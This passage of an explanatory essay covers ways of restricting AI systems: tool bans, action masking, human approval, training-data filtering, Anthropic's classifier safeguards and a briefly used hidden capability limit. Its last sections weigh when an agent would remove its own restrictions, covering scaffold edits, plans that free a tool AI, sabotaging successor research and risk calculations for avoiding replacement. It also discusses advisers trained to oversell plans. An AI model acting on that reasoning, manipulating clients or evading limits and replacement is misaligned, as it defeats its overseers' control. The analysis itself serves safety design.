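| A web browser (WebGPT) | Factual questions | over 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Retrieval of similar text | Predicting words in one dataset | over 43 | under 3.3% | under 1.1 times |
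| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Short programming problems | over 10 | none | about 80 times |

These results support part of each argument. The layer is thin, since adding it took at most a few percent of the resources used for the original training. But it helped more on these tasks than a tenfold increase in that training, so the small amount of resources it took is a poor guide to its effect.

Davidson and colleagues aren't highly confident in any single estimate. Toolformer and GPT-3 differ in more than their tools, and developers tend to test a tool where it should help. On ordinary question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with only about 7 times as much compute. More training also usually improves both maths and translation, while a calculator doesn't help with translation.

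### Where tools help now

The models in that table are several years old. Newer tests of stronger models directly measure how much a tool changes the score, and the effect varies greatly between tasks.

Tools help most with long, exact calculations and with information that the model can't have memorised. In an experiment by Karthikeyan K and colleagues, letting gpt-oss-120b use code freely helped it far more on hard questions about tables than on easy ones. The repair agents that Iskandar and Gamez tested solved fewer tasks without the software logs, whose contents the models could not have learned in training.

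Tools add almost nothing if the model can already do the task or has another source for the same information. The repair agents, for example, did about as well without the developers' chat and the list of known issues, as long as they had the logs. Tools can even lower scores on simple problems, as *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* found with Gemini 3.

None of these tests measures how much the models gain from choosing their own actions, as opposed to having more information. The retrieval method above has the largest compute-equivalent gain in the table, but the model makes no choices in it. A fixed procedure finds text similar to the passage at hand, and a display-only system could use the same procedure. A tester could isolate the value of choosing by letting one copy of a model pick ten searches and giving another copy the results of ten searches picked by a fixed rule.

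Because tools are cheap to add, a ban on them is also hard to enforce once other people have the weights. Even if the developer's scaffold blocks a command, someone else can write a scaffold that runs it. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures applied before a model's abilities reach a level considered dangerous, because later additions could increase those abilities.

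### Masking useless actions

Removing actions can help a system that is still learning, because it wastes fewer attempts. A common method is action masking. The network gives each action a score, and the probability of choosing action a is

e^(score of a) / sum of e^(score) over all actions.

A mask replaces the score of each invalid action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, so the action's probability is practically zero. If four actions have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.25. Masking one raises the probability of each of the other three to 0.33.

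Huang and Ontañón tested invalid action masking in μRTS, a simple strategy game, in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020). The agent controls a worker and a base, and earns a point each time the worker picks up a resource and another when it brings the resource back. For every action, the agent must choose a map square that contains one of its units. Usually only two squares do, so a randomly chosen square is valid 12.5 percent of the time on a four-by-four map and about 0.35 percent of the time on a 24-by-24 map.

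The researchers compared the mask, which is a hard-coded restriction, with a penalty for invalid actions, which is meant to train the restriction into the agent. They also trained agents with the mask, then tested them without it. The table gives average scores over four runs, using the best of four penalty sizes for each map. The researchers counted a score of 40 as solving the task.

| Map | Penalty | Mask | Mask in training only |
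|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the larger maps, most agents that lost points for invalid actions learned to avoid them, but they hardly ever found a reward, so they didn't learn to gather resources. On the ten-by-ten map, they took 8,000 to 17,000 steps to earn their first point, compared with about 250 for agents with the mask. With a heavy penalty of −1 per invalid action, the agent scored 0 even on the smallest map, apparently because the penalty discouraged it from trying anything.

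The mask blocks no useful actions, but removing it after training lowers the agent's score by 6 to 23 points. When an action earns a reward, training raises the agent's rating of that action and lowers its ratings of the alternatives. It leaves the ratings of masked actions alone, so the agent never learns to avoid them. Without the mask, the agent wasted about 165 of its 200 moves on the 16-by-16 map by choosing squares without a unit. A developer who removes a restriction after training may lose performance in this way even if the restriction blocked no useful actions.

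### Removing valid actions

Masking invalid actions is fairly safe because the rules of the game determine which ones are invalid. Removing valid actions that only look unhelpful requires more judgement. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) compares learning curves for larger and smaller sets of actions in several video games.

In StarCraft II, an agent chooses among hundreds of basic actions, each with up to millions of variations. Removing the unnecessary actions clearly raised the final score in a soldier-building task and sped up learning in a resource-gathering task, but made no difference in two simpler tasks. In Obstacle Tower, a game about climbing through a building, agents learned more slowly if they could walk backwards. Backward steps cancel forward ones while an agent is still acting at random. After 100 random choices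 between stepping forwards and backwards, an agent will be about 8 steps from its starting point on average. If it chooses between stepping forwards and standing still, it will be about 50 steps away.

Restricting the actions didn't always help. In five Atari games, agents did about as well with all 18 joystick actions as with only the four to nine that the game needed. In the driving game Enduro, they did better with all 18, although the extra actions did nothing new. In the harder tasks in the shooting game Doom, agents did better with more buttons. With the smallest set, an agent could turn left but not right, so it had to turn three quarters of the way round to face right, which was slower.

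Kanervisto and colleagues recommend starting with only the necessary actions and adding others once the agent can learn. A restriction that helps early in training may hold the agent back later. These results apply less directly to a language model with frozen weights, which doesn't learn its tools by trying them at random.

### The cost of human approval

A developer can also leave every action available but require a person to approve each one. This turns an agent into something close to Karnofsky's tool. Waiting for approval slows the work by a larger factor as agents get faster. If approval takes 30 seconds and the agent needs one second per action, the work takes 31 times as long.

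More reviewers can help only if the agent can choose its next action without waiting for the result of the last one. Even then, an agent this fast would need 30 reviewers, and difficulty hiring can limit how many are available. According to Gwern, the US Air Force found it extremely difficult to recruit and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and there were signs that their workload was leading them to approve actions without properly checking them.

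Requiring a person to approve an action is worthwhile when the review saves more than it costs. A review saves q × c × L on average, where q is the chance that an action is harmful, c is the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, and L is the loss from each harmful action. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch half of those, a review that costs 50 cents of someone's time pays for itself when a harmful action would cost more than 1,000 dollars. It would therefore make sense to review every large bank transfer but not every small refund.

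Reviewers may also catch fewer problems over time, because people check a system less closely as they come to trust it, and they lose the skills they would need to correct it. If the share they caught fell from a half to a tenth, a review would cause the same delay but would be worth its cost only if the potential loss exceeded 5,000 dollars.

### Competition and control

Gwern calls reliance on tool AI a "highly unstable equilibrium". Groups that use agents would have faster systems and, if he is right about learning, more intelligent ones, so groups that use only tools would fall behind. His example is the US military, which insisted it would never use fully autonomous drones. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards. He accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but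 he expects the pressure to use them to continue.

Karnofsky had already answered a version of this argument. He argued that a team willing to ignore ordinary caution and release an agent to beat its rivals would also be unlikely to slow down for a theory of safe goals. He concluded that the remedy is security that prevents people from launching unsafe agents. His reply answers the Singularity Institute, but it doesn't show that a voluntary restriction would last.

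Drexler expects strong pressure to hand tactical decisions to AI systems, but weak pressure to hand over strategic ones. In tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, a delay can mean defeat, so people will give up control. Strategic decisions are less urgent, have higher stakes, and often depend on goals that people find hard to state. A system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest several excellent options, and a person could choose among them with little delay. The chosen strategy can still include fast responses. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy provides for retaliation at very short notice. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

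He makes a similar distinction about research. Human participation can delay a project because the work has to wait for people, but people can set its goals and monitor its results without necessarily delaying it, since the work can continue in the meantime. A lab could therefore automate its experiments and still decide their purpose.

Gwern's main examples, such as trading and drones, are tactical, so he and Drexler agree about much of the evidence. Cases where many small decisions add up to a strategy are harder. Each YouTube recommendation is a minor choice that no person could approve in time, but the improved system was valuable because its recommendations could gradually change what users watched. If managers approve only the overall strategy, they may leave much of it to the system.

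People who keep strategic decisions for themselves also depend on advisers to present the options honestly. Suppose an adviser can either describe a plan accurately or oversell a worse one. The client accepts the accurately described plan with probability 0.6 and gains 10 from it, or accepts the oversold plan with probability 0.9 and gains 8. If training rewards the adviser for the results it brings about, overselling scores 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and accuracy only 0.6 × 10 = 6. Drexler proposes rewarding advice by its value if the client follows it. The accurately described plan then scores 10 and the oversold one 8, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client's choice. Drexler accepts, however, that if developers compete for customers, the most popular systems may be those with the most appealing advice.

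## Knowledge left out of a model and knowledge blocked in it

A developer may want a system that helps with every subject except one, such as biological weapons. Limits on tools and actions do little here, because a written answer alone could do the harm. The developer can either leave the subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, or let the model learn it and screen what people ask. Someone who asks a forbidden question may get nothing useful from either system, but adding the missing knowledge takes far more work than removing the screening.

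### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained some language models from scratch with text related to biological weapons and others without it. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from scientific papers on the unwanted subject. About 92 percent of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training data. A small neural network then checks the rest and removes those that seem to deal with the unwanted subject and not just ordinary biology. Because the word search takes little computing and clears most documents, the whole procedure added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. A stricter version skips the neural network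 and removes every document the word search flags.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The model either picks one of four answers or rates each answer without seeing the others, which makes it harder to guess by comparing them. Guessing was a serious problem with the original questions, since always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. The researchers therefore dropped the multiple-choice questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The table gives scores in percent, and random guessing would score about 25 on the two biology tests.

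| Filter | Filtered field, multiple choice | Filtered field, answers rated separately | School and university subjects | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Word search only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word search, with the network added in the last stage of training | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Word search and network throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

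When the models rated answers separately, filtering lowered their score to about chance. Removing the strictest filter would raise this score by 11.9 points but the general average by only 0.5. Bostrom's dilemma about stunting is much milder if a restriction can affect dangerous tasks so much more than useful ones.

Two of the filtered models have higher average scores on the general tests than the unfiltered one. Nearly all of the larger increase comes from one test, guessing the last word of a passage. This increase probably comes from chance differences between training runs or from the text that replaced the removed documents, so a difference of a point or two in the averages means little.

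The remaining multiple-choice scores of 34 to 35 percent are harder to interpret, because the models may have kept some knowledge of the field or may still have been using clues in the options. The unfiltered model didn't know the field well either, so the experiment shows only that filtering can remove a modest amount of knowledge. It doesn't rule out that a much larger model might work out the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had learned. Danaher raised the same worry about an AI that is allowed to study only peptide chemistry.

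### Training on the missing subject, and supplying it in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the finished models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still knew little about the subject after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have usually failed within several hundred steps.

This is a strong result compared with earlier methods, but 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training. The researchers accept that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They suggest that good text on the subject may be harder to obtain than computing power, since the research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

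Supplying the facts in the prompt had an immediate effect. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. With the summary in view, the filtered models answered well. They had never learned the facts, but they had learned to read, and the filter did nothing to prevent that. A filtered model that can search the web is therefore much less restricted than its score without tools suggests. (If a simple search finds the answer, though, a person could have found it without the model.)

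Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers removed rude and otherwise harmful text from training data, the resulting models sometimes resisted misuse less well after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources. A model can produce an insult without any precise knowledge, and it may need to have seen insults to learn to avoid them.

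The researchers also trained models on false facts about the subject, expecting this to work better than filtering alone. It brought no clear improvement, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The false documents were still about biology, so they may have helped the models recognize plausible answers.

### What safety training costs

A trained-in restriction, such as a learned refusal, falls between filtering and screening. O'Brien and colleagues cite evidence that the safety training behind it typically makes only a shallow change and leaves the underlying ability in the model.

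The researchers' comparison included one such method, circuit breaking, which trains small sets of extra weights to scramble the model's internal processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of other text unchanged. Like filtering, circuit breaking had only a minor effect on general ability. It did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model rated answers separately. It also stopped models from using dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, which filtering could not do. However, it soon lost its effect when the researchers trained the models further on unrelated encyclopedia text, while the filtered models' scores in the restricted field didn't change. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore weaken such a safeguard by accident.

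Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection across the tests, although no defence held in all of them. Whether the side effects stay small also depends on the method. O'Brien and colleagues left out another technique partly because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

These results come from fairly small models that had no training as chat assistants, so they don't show how much ability a leading model loses through safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 doesn't show this either. The company made a version without the training that produces refusals, to test for dangerous abilities, but did not directly compare its performance with that of the finished model. It expected the two to be broadly similar in the abilities relevant to risk.

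Anthropic measured one possible drawback of training a model to refuse harmful requests, which is that it may also refuse acceptable ones on sensitive subjects. Without any added instructions, Mythos 5 refused 0.03 percent of these acceptable requests, compared with 0.35 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.8. The test, which Anthropic designed and ran itself, doesn't show whether the same training made the model worse at mathematics or programming.

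### One model with two levels of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, have the same weights. Anyone could use Fable 5, but it came with additional safeguards. Anthropic lifted some of these in Mythos 5 and provided it to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Comparing the two comes unusually close to directly measuring what a model gains when safeguards are removed.

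Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for particular kinds of request. For cybersecurity, a simple detector first checks the model's internal activity in every conversation. If it finds something suspicious, a language model examines the conversation more closely, and whether the conversation is blocked depends on both results. The training-data filter also works in two stages, with a check that uses little compute on everything and one that uses more on whatever the first flags.

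In the ordinary Claude apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. This fallback usually gives the user a much better answer than a refusal would. Developers who connect their own software to Fable receive an error with a reason unless they have set up a fallback. Besides cybersecurity, Anthropic's launch announcement named biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's output to train a competing one).

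The table compares the two versions with the fallback model. Scores are in percent.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Pro) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| Using a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| Reproducing known software flaws (CyberGym) | 83.8 | close to Opus 4.8 | 78.1 |
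| Writing attack code for flaws in Firefox | 88.4 | close to Opus 4.8 | 8.8 |

Anthropic published no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable. It inferred that they would nearly match those of Opus 4.8, the fallback model, because the classifiers consistently intervened in these tests. If so, lifting the block adds about 80 points on the Firefox task but only about 6 on CyberGym, where the fallback model also does well. A fallback limits users to what the weaker model can do, so the restriction becomes more severe as the gap between the two models grows.

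The safeguards barely affect ordinary software engineering, but Terminal-Bench is an exception. Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 percent of its attempts. If those attempts had been typical and Opus had done them from start to finish, Fable's expected score would have been

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9 percent.

It actually scored 84.3. The classifiers may have intervened mostly on tasks where Mythos has a larger lead, or Opus may have performed poorly on work that another model had begun. With 89 tasks, chance could also explain part of the difference.

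On a general test of harmful requests, Fable responded harmlessly to 96.9 percent and Mythos to 97.1 percent. The classifiers make little difference on these requests, presumably because both versions learned the same refusals in training.

The *System Card* for Anthropic's next release, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026), again describes one model in two forms with different safeguards.

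### Harmless requests that trigger a fallback

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5 percent of Fable sessions. It had made them cautious so it could release the model sooner, and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It didn't say what share of flagged requests were harmless.

The share of flagged sessions that are harmless can be very high even with a good classifier, because few people ask for anything dangerous. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 of them but also flags 3 percent of the harmless sessions, or 2,997. About 97 percent of the flagged sessions are therefore harmless. Even if the classifier were ten times less likely to flag a harmless session, about three quarters of the flagged sessions would still be harmless.

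Long jobs are more likely than short chats to trigger a fallback by mistake because they give the classifier more chances to be wrong. If each harmless step has an independent 0.2 percent chance of being flagged, a five-step conversation has about a 1 percent chance of a fallback, and a 200-step job has about a 33 percent chance. This may be one reason the classifiers intervened so often on Terminal-Bench. It also works against Fable's main advantage, since Anthropic says Fable's lead over other models is largest on long, complex tasks.

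Some harmless requests trigger a fallback because the rule is broad, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't help. Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests, including those from students and medical researchers, to Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic chose the broad rule because it no longer considered blocking a narrow list of weapons questions sufficient. Mythos could help well-resourced groups with risky research, and the same skills are useful for designing gene therapies.

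How much legitimate biology research loses depends on the work. On the hard questions of BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis, Mythos scored 46.1 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 40 percent. The gap may be larger in open-ended research, since Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos's hypotheses to those of Opus-class models in about 80 percent of blind comparisons. Anthropic planned to let selected researchers use Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still in place.

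According to the system card, Fable refused only 0.01 percent of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects. But a request that fell back to Opus and received an answer probably didn't count as a refusal, so the low refusal rate doesn't show how often users got the weaker model's work instead.

### The hidden limit on AI development

Fable had one further safeguard at launch, which users could not see. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison, Fable would be less effective at requests aimed at building frontier language models, such as work on the software for a model's main training run or the design of AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests itself, without notifying the user, but Anthropic could weaken its answers by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity or adding a small set of trained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect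 about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

Anthropic feared that Claude would speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. By the company's own figures, Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but the company argued that technical enforcement would also stop those most willing to break the terms.

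The objections began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to the user is "categorically misaligned AI". He could no longer trust the best model for work in his own field. He considered the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and asked why AI research didn't get a visible classifier too. To him, treating AI research differently made the measure look like a way to protect the company's lead.

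Other critics objected to the restriction itself as well as to the secrecy. Goldman (2026) collected several of their responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype labs use to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that such limits would hold back the use of AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard's proposal that the leading lab keep its top model out of its own frontier research was also a response to this policy.

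The estimate of 0.03 percent addresses only part of this criticism. It covers the requests for which Anthropic expected to weaken the answers, but other researchers doing similar work would also have to wonder whether a poor answer was an ordinary error or a result of the restriction. They couldn't compare the model with and without the restriction, because they couldn't tell when it applied. Some would conclude that the model lacked an ability that Anthropic had suppressed. A visible fallback also affects the answer, but the user can see it and try another tool.

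By June 10, the day after launch, Anthropic had agreed to change the policy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's apology and its explanation of the original choice. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. Hidden safeguards, it said, could be narrower, with very few false alarms, which let the company release Fable sooner. It called this "the wrong tradeoff". From that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

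The change made the restriction visible but didn't remove it. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert added a note to his essay crediting the company with quickly addressing a key concern, though the change did not fully restore his trust.

According to the revised system card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard, which altered the model's abilities while it ran, had also made its reasoning fail repeatedly. Anthropic treated the resulting signs of distress as a possible welfare concern, and found no increase in them with the version it launched. Separately, Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that a US export-control directive led to the suspension of both models on June 12. Anthropic later restored access.

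### Restoring the ability

A developer can lift a block as soon as it decides whom to trust. If a medical laboratory studying a dangerous virus joins Anthropic's access programme, Fable can help it fully from the next request, because the ability was only blocked. If the developer had filtered virology out of the training data, the laboratory would have to supply papers in the prompt, or someone would have to train the model further. Papers might be enough for questions of fact. The tests by O'Brien and colleagues gave the model the answer, so they don't show whether a filtered model could design an experiment with the same help.

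A block is also easier to correct. Anthropic replaced its hidden safeguard within days, and it could extend a classifier to cover an unforeseen danger. If a filter removes too much or too little from the training data, the developer may have to repeat months of training.

A block, like a ban on tools, is hard to enforce once other people have the weights, because the developer can't recall published or stolen copies. Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities. Knowledge left out of a model stays missing in every copy, so filtering is especially useful for models whose weights anyone can download.

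O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining the two for models that stay on the developer's computers. The developer could leave dangerous facts out of the model and keep them in a separate database that only trusted users could connect to it. Giving someone access would be almost as quick as lifting a block, and a thief who took only the weights would not get the facts. But the database would have to contain what those users need, and practical skill is harder to write down than facts.

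## Designing systems that stay useful under restrictions

An external block on an ability works only while it stays in place. So far, the people who might remove such a block have mostly been developers, customers or thieves. An agent that can change its own software might also remove it, so designers need to know when the agent would have a reason to. That reason is stronger the more a restriction hinders the agent, so designers have a safety motive as well as a commercial one for choosing restrictions that hinder it little.

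### Whether an agent has reason to undo its limits

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost every AI system that plans ahead will try to improve itself. Such a system looks for the actions that best serve its goals, which include changing its own software or hardware. The benefits of a good change add up over the system's whole future, so even a long search for one can be worthwhile.

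In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed a more guarded version of Omohundro's claim, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and agents can pursue an aim without feeling one, as most people do when they file tax returns to stay out of trouble.

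Applied to a restriction, the argument has four premises:

- The system has goals that its later actions can still affect.
- More ability would serve those goals.
- The system is able to remove the restriction.
- Removing it costs less, by the standard of those goals, than it brings.

An agent may have no goal that removing its limits would serve. BoMAI, for example, seeks only the reward in its current episode, so it gains nothing from power it could use later. But even a system with no goals of its own might lose its limits by recommending a plan that removes them. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on LessWrong, describes a tool AI that has to find the best plan for reaching some goal with its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This might not be obvious from the plan, since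 the change could be a side effect of many other steps.

A commenter objected that a tool with a limited task and an instruction to stop would have no use for such a plan. Another participant replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't restrict what the plan contains. The reply is correct, but people still have to carry out the plan, and they can protect themselves by checking it first for steps that would give the AI more access or fewer limits.

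More ability may also fail to serve the agent's goals. An agent gains nothing from removing a restriction that doesn't limit what it is trying to do, so an assistant that only answers questions about fabric care has no reason to want a higher refund ceiling. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions rarer cases, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. The philosophical draft *Instrumental Convergence?* raises a broader doubt, concluding that if an agent's desires were random, we should put the odds that it would choose to enhance its own thinking at no better than even. However, developers don't pick goals at random. They train agents to finish jobs, and extra time, memory or tools often help.

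Whether an agent can remove a restriction depends on where the restriction is. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that any agent that can act on its surroundings in versatile enough ways can in principle change its own code, and that more intelligent agents are more likely to learn that they can. An agent with write access to its scaffold could delete a step cap by editing one line. If the cap were enforced on a separate machine, the agent would have to break into that machine or persuade someone to change the setting.

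An agent can also leave a restriction in place and work around it, as people did when they built calculators instead of editing their brains. On Arbital, Yudkowsky attributes such workarounds to a gap between how a system thinks and how it would prefer to think, so he thinks designers should try to keep this gap small even in an agent that isn't meant to improve itself. For instance, if an agent is bad at long sums, its developer could provide a vetted calculator, so the agent would have little reason to write an unvetted one.

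The remaining premise concerns the drawbacks of removing a limit. Removal takes effort, and the agent may get caught or lose people's trust. Bostrom notes that an agent might adopt a new final goal, such as keeping its promises, and let others verify this so that they will make deals with it. It might keep a visible limit for the same reason. Removing a limit could also damage the agent. Omohundro accepted that a faulty edit to a system's goals would be a catastrophe from the system's own point of view, and expected systems to study such changes carefully before making them.

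### Salib's reply

The law professor Peter Salib thinks this last drawback is usually serious enough to reverse the conclusion. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable successor threatens an AI in the same way that advanced AI threatens people. He describes AI systems as having fears and wants, but says his argument requires only that they act as if they did.

In one example, an AI that makes paper clips considers building a better version of itself. If it gives the new version a copy of its objective, each system may count only the clips it makes itself. The two would then compete for metal, and the new version would be better at competing.

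The AI could instead link both versions to one shared count of clips. But during training it may have learned to value something that was only correlated with the count, such as bending metal into the shape of a clip. A successor might find that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting. The original would then consider the successor a failure for bending less metal, even though it made more clips.

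Experiments have produced this kind of mismatch. Salib describes an agent that learned to open locked chests in a virtual world where chests always outnumbered keys. When researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Goals learned this way are spread across a network's weights, and nobody can reliably read them. An AI would have to work out how to do so before it could be sure of passing its own goals on to a retrained successor.

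Salib concludes that an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, recognise the risk of doing so, and align a successor with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves without stopping | High |
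| Recognise risk first, then the others in either order | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks AI systems will most likely learn to recognise the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the improved systems. An AI needs to understand goals and capable systems before it can improve itself on purpose, and that understanding is enough to see the risk. Aligning a successor is harder than improving one because only a small fraction of capable designs are also aligned. People show the same pattern, since most can follow the argument about risk, few can advance AI, and none has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems can influence it.

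He adds that if alignment turned out to be easy, people would probably solve it soon too, because they can already improve AI. That doesn't follow if an AI's method depends on advantages people lack, such as running thousands of experiments on copies of itself.

Salib's argument is strongest when self-improvement means new training, but removing most of the restrictions in use doesn't involve training. Extending a timer, enlarging a context window or opening a network connection leaves the weights unchanged, along with any goals stored in them. Salib considers a similar case, an AI that only gives itself faster hardware, and accepts that the risk to the AI is relatively low. He suggests that a much faster system might still develop new priorities, but this is less convincing than his case against retraining. An AI that avoided training a successor because of the risk to itself could still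 be willing to remove its timer.

The argument also depends on how much the agent stands to gain. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 60 units of what it values under a restriction and 80 without it. Suppose also that removal has a probability q of changing its goals so badly that it achieves nothing by its present standard. Removal is then worthwhile if

(1 − q) × 80 > 60,

which means that q is below 25 percent. If the agent could achieve 600 units without the restriction, it would accept any risk below 90 percent. Severe restrictions thus give an agent reason to take greater risks with its own goals.

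Keeping the restriction may also be risky for the agent, since developers tend to stop running a model once they have a better one. If the restricted agent had a 50 percent chance of being replaced before it achieved anything, its expected result would fall to 30 units. It would then accept a risk of up to 62.5 percent to reach 80 units, if removing the restriction also prevented its replacement.

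An agent could reduce the risk by testing a change on a copy and keeping the old version, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive. Such a test might miss a change in goals that affects behaviour only later. Salib's argument also depends on the agent judging changes by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues mention the worry that intelligent systems will replace their goals with easier ones, and a system that did so would have no reason to protect the old ones.

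Understanding a risk isn't always enough to stop someone from taking it. People continue to develop AI, for example, despite knowing its risks. Salib attributes this partly to arms races, and thinks AI systems could cooperate better because they may be few and able to read each other's code. But he also suggests that AI systems might corrupt data or add bugs to research software to prevent people from building successors. He presents this as a possible protection against superintelligence, but a lab would be right to treat it as sabotage.

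So far, AI systems have not visibly held back work on their successors. For example, Claude has led a growing share of Anthropic's AI research. This is weak evidence against Salib's prediction, because people assigned the work and the prediction concerns systems that pursue their own goals. His argument gives designers some reason for hope, but they still need restrictions that would hold against an agent with a reason to remove them.

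### Choosing a limit that separates tasks

A good limit barely reduces an AI's performance on the intended task but greatly reduces it on the unwanted one. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues applied to training data came close, since it lowered scores much more in the filtered field than on general tests. At the other extreme, a developer could seal an AI's computers in concrete. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls such an AI "safe, but useless".

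According to the same page, opening a channel to make the AI useful also gives up the safety. If the AI may speak to only one person, Alice, and she uses its instructions to build a technology that no human could have invented, she has to do many things she doesn't understand. The AI can then, in effect, act in the world through her.

This argument depends on Alice being unable to check the work. Many useful answers are hard to find but easy to check. If she asks for the prime factors of a very large number, she can multiply them together and test whether each is prime. The channel could carry only the digits of those factors, and a wrong answer would fail the check. For tasks like this, a narrow channel greatly reduces the danger with little loss of usefulness. It offers much less protection when the AI designs a new drug, because a reviewer can't easily see everything the drug will do.

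Yudkowsky raises a different obstacle in Arbital's *Limited AGI*. A general AI thinks about cars and planes using the same underlying methods, not separate modules, so a developer can't build a strong module for one and a weak module for the other. He is similarly sceptical of proposals to make an AI less ambitious by removing its "drive" or "emotion", because an agent that picks the action with the highest expected score may have no such part to remove. To choose a good limit, designers therefore need to understand which processes inside the system are separate.

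The evidence from language models partly supports him. The filtering experiments found that knowledge of one field can be fairly separable from the rest of what a model knows. Skill at attacking software is harder to separate from skill at repairing it, and the classifiers that Anthropic used to block attacks also interrupted ordinary command-line work.

Limits outside the network don't have to match its internal structure. A shop can let its assistant look up orders but not change addresses, even though the same weights handle both. But this works only if the permitted tools are narrow. A tool that runs any program lets the assistant do anything it can write a program to do, so the developer would have to separate the permitted abilities from the forbidden ones inside the model.

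### Caps near human level

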